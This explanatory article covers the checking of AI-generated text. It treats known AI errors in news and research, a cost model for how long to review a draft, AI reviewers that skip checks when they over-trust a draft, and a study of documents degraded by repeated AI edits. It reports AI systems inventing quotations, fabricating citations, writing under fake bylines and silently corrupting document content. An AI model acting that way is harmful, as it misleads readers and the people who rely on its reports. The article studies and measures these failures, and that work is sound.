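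In newsrooms, the clue sometimes comes from outside the text, where rereading would not find it. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a round-up published on 10 July, describes an AI-written column that the Mississippi Free Press had published under a fake author's name. The supposed journalist raised no suspicion until they sent an invoice in a different name. Wired had caught another purported freelancer in the same way a year earlier.

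News organisations also find other people's errors. According to Bove, The New York Times exposed the invented quotations in *The Future of Truth* in the week before 24 May 2026. The book had a foreword by a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist and endorsements from other prominent journalists, which may have reassured readers, although people who endorse a book don't normally check its quotations. Tobitt reports that the Times has also published an AI-generated summary of a Canadian politician's views as a direct quote.

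### Errors that nobody has found

These cases are known because someone found the error and made it public. They show how errors can get past checks, but not how many remain undiscovered. They probably also overrepresent famous organisations and invented sources, since outsiders have more reason to examine a KPMG report than a small firm's internal memo, and it is easier to prove that a source doesn't exist than that a summary is misleading.

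Statistics on discovery delays have a similar bias because they include only errors that someone has found. The errors with the longest delays may not be included yet. For example, a false figure in a 2024 report that nobody has questioned has already gone undetected for longer than KPMG's 227 days.

A random sample gives a better estimate because it doesn't depend on somebody having complained. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells citation-checking tools, to examine just over 4,000 publications from 2025 for their article in Nature. The sample came from five large publishers and covered many fields. Grounded AI's software ranked the publications by risk, and Nature's reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found at least one invalid reference in 65. The references in another 22 were genuine, and 13 publications remained unclear.

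That is about one publication in 62, roughly seven times the rate Topaz's team found for the same year. The two samples covered different fields and kinds of publication, and the software used different rules. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications as carrying some risk, and the reporters didn't check the lower-ranked ones by hand.

Publicised cases also leave out the errors that checks catch before publication. Grounded AI's chief executive told Nature that its software flags about ten times as many problem citations in manuscripts submitted to publishers as in published work. If that is right, publishers already remove a large share of these citations. One journal editor rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

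Neither sample measures distortion or omission. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that researchers are far from being able even to detect inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations, which he called a "bigger and more important problem" than invented ones.

### AI debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but cause extra work later. *AI Debt* (2026) applies the idea to AI output that people produce faster than they validate it. The debt has a principal, an interest rate and a debtor, but the extra work frequently falls to someone other than the debtor. Judges, teachers, clients and colleagues may all have to check or correct text that saved someone else time.

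An error becomes harder to correct as other documents repeat it. A wrong figure in a draft at first affects one sentence. Once a manager puts it into a budget and a journalist quotes the budget, somebody has to find and correct all three documents, and may struggle to trace the figure to its source. An AI system that revises the draft again can introduce more errors.

Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that unchecked text creates a debt only when someone carries it into a later claim or decision. A list of speculative ideas can stay unverified for years without harm if everyone knows it is speculative. This also answers the objection that people can't verify everything an AI system writes, since much of it is never used in a later claim or decision.

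The comparison with debt is weaker when it comes to who bears the consequences. A borrower normally agrees to repay a lender who has agreed to the loan, but someone who receives an unchecked report hasn't agreed to anything and may not know that it still needs checking. In this respect AI debt is closer to pollution, where one party benefits and others are harmed. The sender can suffer some of the consequences too, as when Deloitte had to refund the Australian government in 2025 over a report containing AI-generated content. But the government was a paying client, whereas a reader who repeats a false claim from a free report has no one to claim compensation from.

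It is also hard to know how much work skipping the checks will cause later. Checking takes a fairly predictable amount of time, such as the twelve and a half hours estimated earlier for a report with 150 sourced claims. Repairing the consequences of not checking could take no work, if the text happens to be right, or far more than the original document took. A sender who has been lucky several times may conclude that the checks were never needed.

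When one person checks a report, other readers may still have to check it themselves. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If ten colleagues each verify the 150-claim report properly, they spend a total of 125 hours on work that would have taken the sender 12.5 hours.

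Correcting an error late may not undo its effects. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* found that other researchers cited the fake papers an average of 4.1 more times each after the journal had retracted them. That 2023 analysis isn't about AI-written text, but the same thing could easily happen to a withdrawn AI-written report, because deleting a report from KPMG's website, for example, wouldn't remove it from the articles that quoted it.

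To fix this, Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a "decision gate". Before work moves to its next stage, someone examines the claims that stage depends on, and an accountable person either has any remaining checks done or explicitly accepts the risk of skipping them. They also want a record of what has been checked, by whom and when, so that a colleague who receives the report can see which claims still need checking rather than rechecking everything.

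## Deciding how much of a document to check

A decision gate makes somebody responsible for a text, but that person still has to decide how long to check it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how the best amount of checking depends on the chance that a draft is wrong and the harm an error would do.

Lijo, an independent researcher, imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Whoever later discovers the wrong figures may lose far more than the 28 minutes the second analyst seemed to save.

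### When another minute of checking pays

The model covers a single draft with at most one error that matters. It needs four numbers:

- q is the chance that the draft contains the error.
- k is the average time, in minutes, that a reviewer needs to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair the error once the reviewer has found it.
- c is the time the error costs later if it escapes, whoever has to spend it.

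The chance of finding the error comes from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, which goes back to US Navy work in the 1940s. If the error is there, the chance that a reviewer finds it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/k)

With k = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%. Each further five minutes finds 63% of the remaining errors, so it finds fewer than the five minutes before.

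To see when checking pays, consider the first minute. The error is there with probability q, and if so, the reviewer has a chance of about 1/k of finding it in that minute. Finding it saves c − R minutes, because a repair now replaces the larger cost later. The minute is therefore worth about q(c − R)/k minutes, and it pays only if this comes to more than one. That happens when q is greater than

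k / (c − R)

This is the threshold. If q is below it, the best choice is not to check at all. If q is above it, the reviewer should continue until the chance that the draft has an error they have missed, which is q × exp(−V/k), has fallen to the threshold. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = k × ln(q / threshold)

In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so an error that escapes review takes up ten hours. The threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. If 20% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should check each one for about 16 minutes. This catches 96% of the errors, and 0.85% of drafts still go out with errors.

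### What over-trust costs

A reviewer who believes that only 2% of those drafts are wrong will check for about four minutes instead of 16. Errors then escape in 8.5% of drafts, ten times as many as with the 16-minute check. The reviewer finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner, counting the repairs they no longer make, but the additional errors later take up an average of 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

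Overestimating the error rate does less harm than underestimating it. If 2% of drafts are wrong but a reviewer believes 20% are, they check for nearly 12 minutes too long. The extra checking also catches more errors, so the net loss is only about seven minutes. Lijo advises erring "in the paranoid direction".

### Better models and easier checks

When the model's error rate is above the threshold, a reviewer who follows the formula lets the same share of drafts go out wrong, whatever that rate is. If a better model reduces the share of wrong drafts from 20% to 2%, the best checking time falls from 16 minutes to four, but 0.85% of drafts still go out wrong. That figure starts to fall only once the model's error rate drops below the threshold, when the reviewer stops checking altogether.

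The reviewer could go on checking for 16 minutes and let through a tenth as many errors, but with these figures the extra checking would take more time than it saved.

Reviewing everything also limits how much time AI can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. Lijo calculates that even an instant, perfect model couldn't make this work more than 3.7 times faster unless reviewing became quicker.

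Easier checking does reduce escaped errors. If links to the right page of each source halve k to 2.5 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.42%. With 20% of drafts wrong, the reviewer then checks for about ten minutes instead of 16 and lets through half as many errors. (If few drafts are wrong, easier checking can lengthen the check, because it makes checking worthwhile where it barely was before.)

But a check can get faster without getting easier. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people took 46 seconds to reach a correct judgment with the full source, 33 with the retrieved passages, and 25 with the AI explanations. Overall accuracy was similar with the full source and the passages, but people who used the explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers when about 70% were right. In Lijo's terms, the passages seem to have reduced k, while the explanations made people believe that q was lower than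 it was.

### Longer documents

Lijo doesn't extend the model to long documents, but the formulas can be applied to them. Suppose a document is ten times longer, with one error somewhere in it, and finding the error takes ten times as long, so k = 50. With the same R and c, the threshold rises to 8.5%. If the chance of an error is still 20%, a careful reviewer checks for 43 minutes and lets an error through in 8.5% of documents, the same rate as the over-trusting reviewer had with the short ones.

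| Case | Drafts that are wrong | k | Best or chosen checking time | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short document | 20% | 5 min | 16 min | 0.85% |
| Reviewer believes 2% are wrong | 20% | 5 min | 4 min | 8.5% |
| Better model | 2% | 5 min | 4 min | 0.85% |
| Easier checking | 20% | 2.5 min | 10 min | 0.42% |
| Document ten times longer | 20% | 50 min | 43 min | 8.5% |

Checking stops being worthwhile sooner in the long document because each minute covers a smaller part of the text and is less likely to find an error, so a reviewer who stops sooner isn't being careless. To bring the threshold back to 0.85%, a missed error would have to waste about 98 hours instead of ten. A longer document is also more likely to contain an error, which would justify a longer check but wouldn't change the threshold.

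Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, find a similar effect when a reviewer makes a fixed number of checks. If a document has two false claims and the reviewer checks five claims at random, they miss both false ones 22% of the time when the document has 10 claims and 88% of the time when it has 80. Suppose half of all documents have no false claims and the rest have two. If five checks find no errors, the chance that the document is error-free rises to 82% for the short document but only 53% for the long one. Reaching 80% takes 5 checks out of 10 or 40 out of 80, so the number of checks must grow roughly in proportion to length. Length matters less if the number of false claims grows with it.

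A reviewer can also apply the threshold to one claim at a time. If a claim takes five minutes to verify and a missed error wastes 590 minutes more than a repair takes, verifying the claim is worthwhile when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 5/590, which is again 0.85%. In the 150-claim report, spending the full twelve and a half hours would be just worthwhile if 1% of claims were wrong. If 0.1% were wrong, it wouldn't be, unless a missed error wasted more than about 83 hours. A claim that takes one minute to verify has a threshold of 0.17%, so it can make sense to check the quick claims and leave some of the slow ones.

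The order matters too if some sections are riskier than others. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) explains a rule from search theory, which is to put effort wherever it currently brings the highest return. Take two sections with k = 5, one with a 20% chance of an error and the other with 5%. Under this rule, the reviewer spends the first seven minutes on the riskier section, by which time the chance of a missed error there has fallen to 5%, and then divides the remaining time equally. Starting at page 1 and reading until time runs out makes sense only if the riskiest material comes first.

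### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, which are easier to study than people because the experimenter can control the error rate they assume. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-written briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. The figures came from filings published after the models' training data were collected, so the reviewer couldn't have learned them in training. Each brief was either correct or contained one wrong figure that Lijo had planted.

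The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time and needed nine lookups to check everything. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. The formula gives a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. It checked nothing in three out of four reviews at an error rate of 2%, and checked every line in all reviews at 10% and above. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

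Lijo then made the reviewer over-trust the drafts by telling it that 3% were wrong when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure passed in 22.5% of the briefs. None passed when the reviewer knew the true rate. Using the times given in the instructions, over-trust saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later work.

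The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so all the harm came from not checking. A warning didn't help much. When Lijo told another group of reviewers to treat the 3% figure as unverified, 26 of 40 reviews described it as unverified but checked nothing.

The experiment used one model and gave it explicit costs, so it shows little about how people would behave. It also couldn't test the prediction that missed errors stay constant as models improve, because the model always found the planted error with nine lookups.

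In one case, checking was a waste of time. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 140 briefs and made no errors of its own. Having Sonnet review Haiku's work took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and neither method let an error through.

### The break-even cost of an error

The cost of an escaped error, c, is often the hardest of the model's four numbers to estimate because it depends on who uses the document and for what. Lijo suggests calculating a break-even cost instead, which is the time a shortcut saves divided by the additional errors it lets through. If using AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, the break-even cost is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. The shortcut is worthwhile if c is lower than that.

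For the over-trusting AI reviewer, the break-even cost was about 95 minutes, far below the 600 in its instructions.

Lijo also applies the calculation to an experiment with management consultants, who worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, averaging 37.7 minutes. Consultants given GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting averaged 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They were 11.5 minutes faster and gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the break-even point was 47 minutes lost per wrong answer. For consultants given GPT-4 without the introduction, it was 49 minutes.

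So the AI was worth using on this task only if somebody could catch and undo a wrong answer within about 48 minutes, not much longer than the task itself took. GPT-4 is an old model, but a reviewer can do the same calculation for any shortcut, including skipping a check. The reviewer only has to judge whether an error would take more or less time to catch and undo than the break-even figure, which is easier than estimating the exact time.

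### One error that matters

Long documents often contain several errors, and these probably cluster. A reviewer who finds one therefore has reason to suspect more and to check for longer than planned, whereas Lijo's reviewer fixes the checking time in advance. Stopping at the first error could leave most of the errors in the text, though it does little harm if there is only one.

The search formula is also a simplification. When Lijo tried differently shaped detection curves, the formula for the best checking time no longer held, and the escape rate changed with the quality of the model. But Lijo proves that the finding about over-trust holds whatever the curve's shape: underestimating the error rate never makes a reviewer take longer or let fewer errors through.

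### A known error rate

No model comes with a reliable figure for how often it will be wrong on a particular kind of document. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold, someone would have to check about 352 drafts of that kind and find no errors.

Without such a figure, people go by the signs they have. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw how uncertain the AI was about its overall answer used web searches to check 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. Those who saw no uncertainty information didn't check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. But such a signal helps only if it is accurate. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) find that people put in less effort when an AI prediction looks confident, which could be harmful if the confidence is misplaced.

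Knowing the true rate may not be enough either, because the model treats k as fixed, while the low-prevalence effect would raise k as errors become rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred.

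*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images, knowing in advance what share of the cells were cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority view of several people slightly increased the miss rate, because most of them tended to miss the same cells.

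If reading works the same way, a better model could lead to more escaped errors. Suppose the share of wrong drafts falls from 20% to 2%, but k doubles from 5 to 10 minutes because reviewers become less alert. The threshold also doubles, and 1.7% of drafts go out wrong instead of 0.85%.

### A reader who pays for misses

Lijo's reviewer counts all the time lost to an escaped error, including other people's, but many reviewers have no reason to. If an escaped error loses people 600 minutes in total but the reviewer expects to lose only 30 of them, their threshold for checking is 5/(30 − 10), or 25%. If 20% of drafts are wrong, this reviewer does best by not checking, even if they know the error rate exactly.

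People seem to respond to such incentives. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy earned them more money and when the AI's explanation was easier to check.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the conflict between a worker and an employer who bear different costs. In the model, a rational worker can delegate too much to the AI and check too little of its output, leaving the employer worse off than before AI. A very small difference in how well a worker checks can also determine whether they verify AI output or simply accept it.

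Paying people for accurate work gets more expensive as AI improves. If the AI is wrong once in 100 tasks, careful checking affects the result only once in 100 tasks, so a bonus for correct work gives people little reason to check. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. It may even lead a company to choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment scheme based only on observed accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

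Their solution is to plant errors in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus to people who correct them. The incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants instead of how many the AI makes. Planted errors might also counter the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that people searching for a rare letter missed it less often when the researchers mixed in extra trials that contained it and gave feedback afterwards. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so planting misspelled names probably wouldn't help readers notice a misrepresented source. Someone also has to make sure every planted error is removed before the document is used.

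### Ignoring, trusting or verifying

Lijo's reviewer has already decided to use the document, but someone with a full inbox can also leave it unread. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore a research paper, use it without checking, or verify it and use it only if it is correct. Beforehand, they know only the author's reputation, the probability that a paper by that author is correct.

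Verifying a result is better than ignoring it if the expected benefit of a correct result outweighs the effort of checking. It is better than trusting the result if the expected damage from an error outweighs that effort, which is much the same reasoning as Lijo's threshold. If a correct result is worth 1, a wrong one does damage of 2 and checking takes effort equivalent to 0.2, readers verify authors who are right between 20% and 90% of the time, ignore those below this range and trust those above it. The range shrinks to between 50% and 75% if the effort rises to 0.5, and disappears if it reaches two-thirds.

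Kuhle argues that AI pushes readers in this direction by making papers easier to write. The number of papers grows while readers' total attention stays the same, so each check takes time from more and more other papers and becomes harder to justify. Readers then ignore unknown authors and use well-known authors' work without checking it. As the effort of writing approaches zero, so does the share of papers that anyone verifies, and people choose which ones to use by reputation alone. The journalists who repeated claims from the KPMG report may have reasoned this way.

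Journals also decide how much to check a paper when they reject or accept it without review, or send it to referees. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it named only its Nobel prize-winning co-author, and 65% did when it named only a junior co-author.

The model assumes that verification always gives the right answer, but Kuhle shows that the range of authors readers verify still shrinks from both sides if checks sometimes miss errors. In the model, the range widens again if AI reduces the attention needed to check a paper proportionally faster than it reduces the effort needed to write one. In Kuhle's example, the attention needed falls twice as fast, and readers eventually verify every paper.

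## How repeated AI edits damage a document

A verified document may not stay correct once an AI model edits it again. Suppose somebody checks the 20,000-word report on Monday. Over the following week, colleagues ask a model to reorder the sections, convert the amounts to euros and split the appendix into separate files. None of these requests is meant to change the facts, but each one gives the model a chance to corrupt a figure or drop a paragraph, and the next edit then starts from the damaged text.

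In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured how this damage builds up. In their test, DELEGATE-52, models make long series of edits to documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes, subtitles and sheet music.

### An edit and its inverse

Researchers normally grade an edit by comparing it with a correct version, but writing thousands of correct versions by hand would be very expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only reversible edits. The model follows one instruction, then a second that undoes the first, and a perfect model would end up with the original document. The researchers call this pair of edits a round trip.

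One test document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model splits the ledger into one file per expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the split, it merges those files into a single ledger in date order. If the model drops an expense or changes $45 to $54 along the way, the merged ledger no longer matches the original.

The next round trip starts from the merged ledger, with any mistakes left uncorrected, and uses a different edit, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. Ten round trips make 20 edits.

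The test has 310 of these set-ups, which the researchers call work environments. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of instructions, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edits don't need. The extra files are included because people often give a model more material than a job requires. The Hack Club files include its chart of accounts and reimbursement policy.

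The researchers wrote a scoring program for each domain. The recipe program bases 40% of the score on the ingredients, 40% on the steps and 20% on the tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score severely. A score of 75 out of 100 therefore means that a quarter of the content, as the program weighs it, is missing or wrong, regardless of how many words have changed.

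### Scores after 20 edits

All 19 models damaged the documents. The three best lost 25% of the content on average after 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. The table shows those three and GPT 4o, an older model. A large failure here is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure by edit 20 |
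|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for unsupervised editing in a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Python code was the only domain where most models, 17 of 19, met this threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 domains.

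People who mostly edit reports have some reason to expect worse results than programmers get. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, scores averaged 97.3 for science and engineering documents and 89.9 for everyday ones. Scores were slightly higher for documents with a repetitive structure and slightly lower for those closest to ordinary prose.

Good results on early edits are a weak predictor of results on later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but their final scores were 48.3 and 64.1.

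The damage slows down as the edits continue. If Gemini had lost 3.2% of the remaining content on every round trip, as it did on the first, it would have finished at about 72 instead of 81. This is probably partly because some edits were repeated. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 ended at 87.1 when it repeated one edit and its inverse ten times, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied. But when the researchers extended the series to 100 edits, GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7 and was still declining.

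### A few large failures

Large failures accounted for at least 80% of the total damage for every model. Between these failures, a document often came through a round trip almost intact. Most documents didn't degrade gradually, although the averages give that impression.

With Gemini, 62% of runs had no large failure. The paper's averages imply that the other 38% lost about 50 points each to large failures. The corresponding losses are about 48 points for GPT 5.4 and 54 for Claude 4.6 Opus. So a document that has been through many edits is more likely to be either mostly fine or badly damaged than to be 25% wrong.

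Better models had fewer large failures, and had them later. They weren't clearly better at avoiding small losses, which added up to between 3 and 8 points per run for strong and weak models alike. (The weakest models had little left to lose after the first few edits, which flatters them here.)

This pattern makes spot checks risky. After three good edits, a reviewer may reasonably trust the model and skip the fourth check, but the first three are little evidence of whether the fourth will fail. In *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, a reply to the paper, software engineer Danjou argues that rare, severe errors in normal-looking text are the kind human reviewers miss. This is the low-prevalence effect again, though DELEGATE-52 can't confirm this because it had no human reviewers.

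Rephrasing seems to damage a document more gradually. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) had a model rephrase clinical notes five times, each time from its own previous version. The notes kept the overall picture but lost details, so software trained on them became progressively worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine detail, though it stayed about as good at predicting whether a patient would return to hospital.

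*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed arguments through 11 rounds of AI revision. Each edit stayed close to the previous version, but the meaning of the whole argument drifted as the edits accumulated. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before could approve all 11 and still end up with a different argument.

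### Why corrupted text is harder to notice

Laban and colleagues separated deletion from corruption by counting the items in each document, such as ledger entries or recipe ingredients, before and after the edits. Suppose a ledger starts with 100 entries, ends with 90 and scores 70 out of 100. The ten missing entries account for 10 of the 30 lost points, and the other 20 count as corruption.

For GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet it accounted for 22% to 27%, so most of the damage was errors in the content that remained.

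This method can mistake deletion for corruption. If a model drops one entry and invents another, the count stays the same and the whole loss is classed as corruption. When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, the gap between models was much smaller, with deletion making up 28% of failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o. Corruption still exceeded deletion for the best models under both methods.

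A reviewer who knows the earlier version can find signs of missing text without reading closely, such as a shorter file, numbering that skips from 4 to 6, or a ledger with 90 entries instead of 100. In IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket recommends word-count checks for documents that shouldn't change, which would catch many deletions.

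When an AI edit corrupts an entry by changing a dose from 15 mg to 50 mg, the word count stays the same and the sentence still makes sense. Checking a ledger's total can expose a changed amount, but not a travel expense moved to the food category. To catch such errors, the reviewer has to compare the entry with the original.

Asking another model whether two versions mean the same thing is a poor substitute for domain-specific scoring. Laban and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 on pairs of similar length, where a difference in length couldn't reveal the damage. Its ratings correlated only 0.47 with the domain-specific scores, and AI judges tended to overrate damaged documents that looked similar to the originals.

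### Longer documents

The researchers also gave GPT 5.4 the same edits on documents of six lengths. On 1,000-token documents, it scored 97.3 after two edits and 91.4 after 20. On 10,000-token documents, it scored 90.1 after two and 59.9 after 20. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points at the start and 3.6 by the end, so a trial with only a few edits would greatly underestimate the effect of length.

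This experiment used one model and one document from each of five domains: accounting, calendars, playlists, satellite data and spreadsheets. All five documents are lists, so the researchers could shorten them without making them incoherent. With so few documents the scores are noisy, and after two edits the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the 1,000-token ones. The downward trend over 20 edits is much clearer.

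Even the longest version is only a little over a third as long as the 20,000-word report. Extending the line to predict a score for the report would be wrong, because nobody knows whether the loss per 1,000 tokens stays the same, and prose is different from a playlist. But the result gives no reason to think that 20 of these edits would damage a long report less than a short one.

Irrelevant files made things worse too. GPT 5.4 finished at 77.8 without them, compared with 71.5 with them.

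### Was the test too harsh?

After the paper attracted a lot of attention, its authors published a clarification on 15 May. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with limited human intervention and notes that many real systems include verification and human oversight. It gives the loss for strong models as 19% to 34%, which matches the top five models rather than the top three. Laban told IT Brew that the results "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction".

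The test measured what happens when nobody reviews the edits, which is what a person deciding whether to review them needs to know. It is a bad forecast for an office where somebody reviews every edit, but the surveys of how often people check suggest that unreviewed edits are common.

A stronger objection is that the models in the main experiment had no tools and regenerated the edited files in full, so any part of the document could change. Laban and colleagues also tested four models with tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and the scores fell by a further 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 went from 71.5 to 68.3.

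The programmer Simon Willison was suspicious of this result. In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, he wrote that reading a file and writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step", because a model with these tools can still regenerate everything. GPT 5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits and wrote files out directly for about half. The experiment therefore shows that a basic set of tools didn't help, but not whether good editing tools would, and the authors accept that their set-up doesn't represent production systems.

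The edits were also demanding, because the researchers wanted tasks that transform the whole document and left out jobs that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Correcting a name in one paragraph should be far safer than splitting a ledger into a dozen files. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, tasks with one kind of operation scored 94.0 on average, while tasks with five scored 82.6. Splitting and merging was the hardest operation, but its correlation with scores was tiny, at −0.08, so restructuring is a useful warning sign but doesn't reliably predict damage.

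Finally, the drop after one round trip includes errors from two edits, one in each direction. Someone who splits a ledger and never merges it again would get only the errors from splitting. If the two steps are equally risky, the loss per edit is about half the loss per round trip, or 1.6 points for Gemini's first edit. The published figures already count 20 edits rather than ten, so they shouldn't be halved.

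The same design can make models look better than they are. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the instruction, and a partial edit is easier to undo. A careless split also gets a full score if it happens to merge back neatly. Danjou seems about right that the 25% is a proxy for cumulative drift and doesn't predict what the next edit will do.

### Where scores stand now

The paper covers only models available by March 2026, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 80.9. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models. These would probably score higher, perhaps much higher, given that OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4.

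Later tests suggest that the problem persists, although they use different tasks and scoring, so their results can't be converted into DELEGATE-52 scores. *DocOps* (July 2026) tested agents on files in their original formats. The agents performed substantially worse when a task had many dependent steps or required them to preserve the document's structure.

In November, *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on Microsoft Word documents. Many struggled even with single operations, and the strongest did worse when combining several edits in one document. The documents were artificial, designed to isolate particular Word features, so the scores don't measure how often an ordinary edit goes wrong.

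*WordInferBench* (2026), also from November, scores the requested change and the rest of the document separately. An output passes the preservation check only if the evaluator finds no difference in the objects it compares outside the requested change. This is a good standard for reviewers too, because a model can make exactly the requested change and still damage another page.

### Limiting the damage

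The simplest protection is to keep an untouched original where the model can't overwrite it, and to save a copy after every edit. If a table turns out to be wrong after the twelfth edit, the reviewer can find the edit that damaged it and restore the version before it. Greene similarly recommends that agents save their output at each stage so that people can trace what happened. Comparing the latest version with the original is also the only way to see gradual drift.

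Where possible, the model should make targeted edits, which change only a specified passage. The programmer Armin Ronacher shows how this works in coding tools. The model supplies the file name, the old text and the replacement. The software checks the request and makes the change, or returns an error so that the model can try again. The model doesn't rewrite the rest of the document, so it can't corrupt that text.

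Some products already do this as standard. Claude's editing tool uses search and replace, and OpenAI's Codex applies patches (Willison, July 2026). Someone who pastes a report into an ordinary chat and asks for a corrected version may get the whole text regenerated, but they can ask for a list of replacements instead and apply those themselves.

The case for targeted edits rests mostly on the risk that a full rewrite will damage text that needed no change, as few studies compare the two methods directly. *MemMend* (2026) had a model correct its answers to 886 questions, either with local patches or by rewriting the whole answer. Patches scored 0.8 points higher on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, but their effect on an AI judge's quality ratings was unclear. The gain may well be larger for long documents, which contain much more text that a rewrite could damage.

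It also helps to tell the model to leave the rest of the document alone. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that models fixing bugs often changed more code than necessary. Explicitly telling them to preserve the existing code reduced the unnecessary changes in all 50 settings tested, and the fixes worked slightly more often in 40 of them. Larger models didn't consistently change less. However, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that repeated rewriting can distort information even when the prompt asks the model to preserve the meaning.

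Some jobs, such as splitting a ledger or reorganising a report by region, affect every page and so can't be done as targeted edits. The reviewer should check the result of these jobs before asking for another edit. Lijo's threshold of 0.85% suggests that this check is worth the time, since Gemini had a large failure in 6.5% of its first round trips, or roughly 3% per edit if both directions are equally risky. If a newer model failed a third as often and the costs were the same, checking would still be barely worthwhile.

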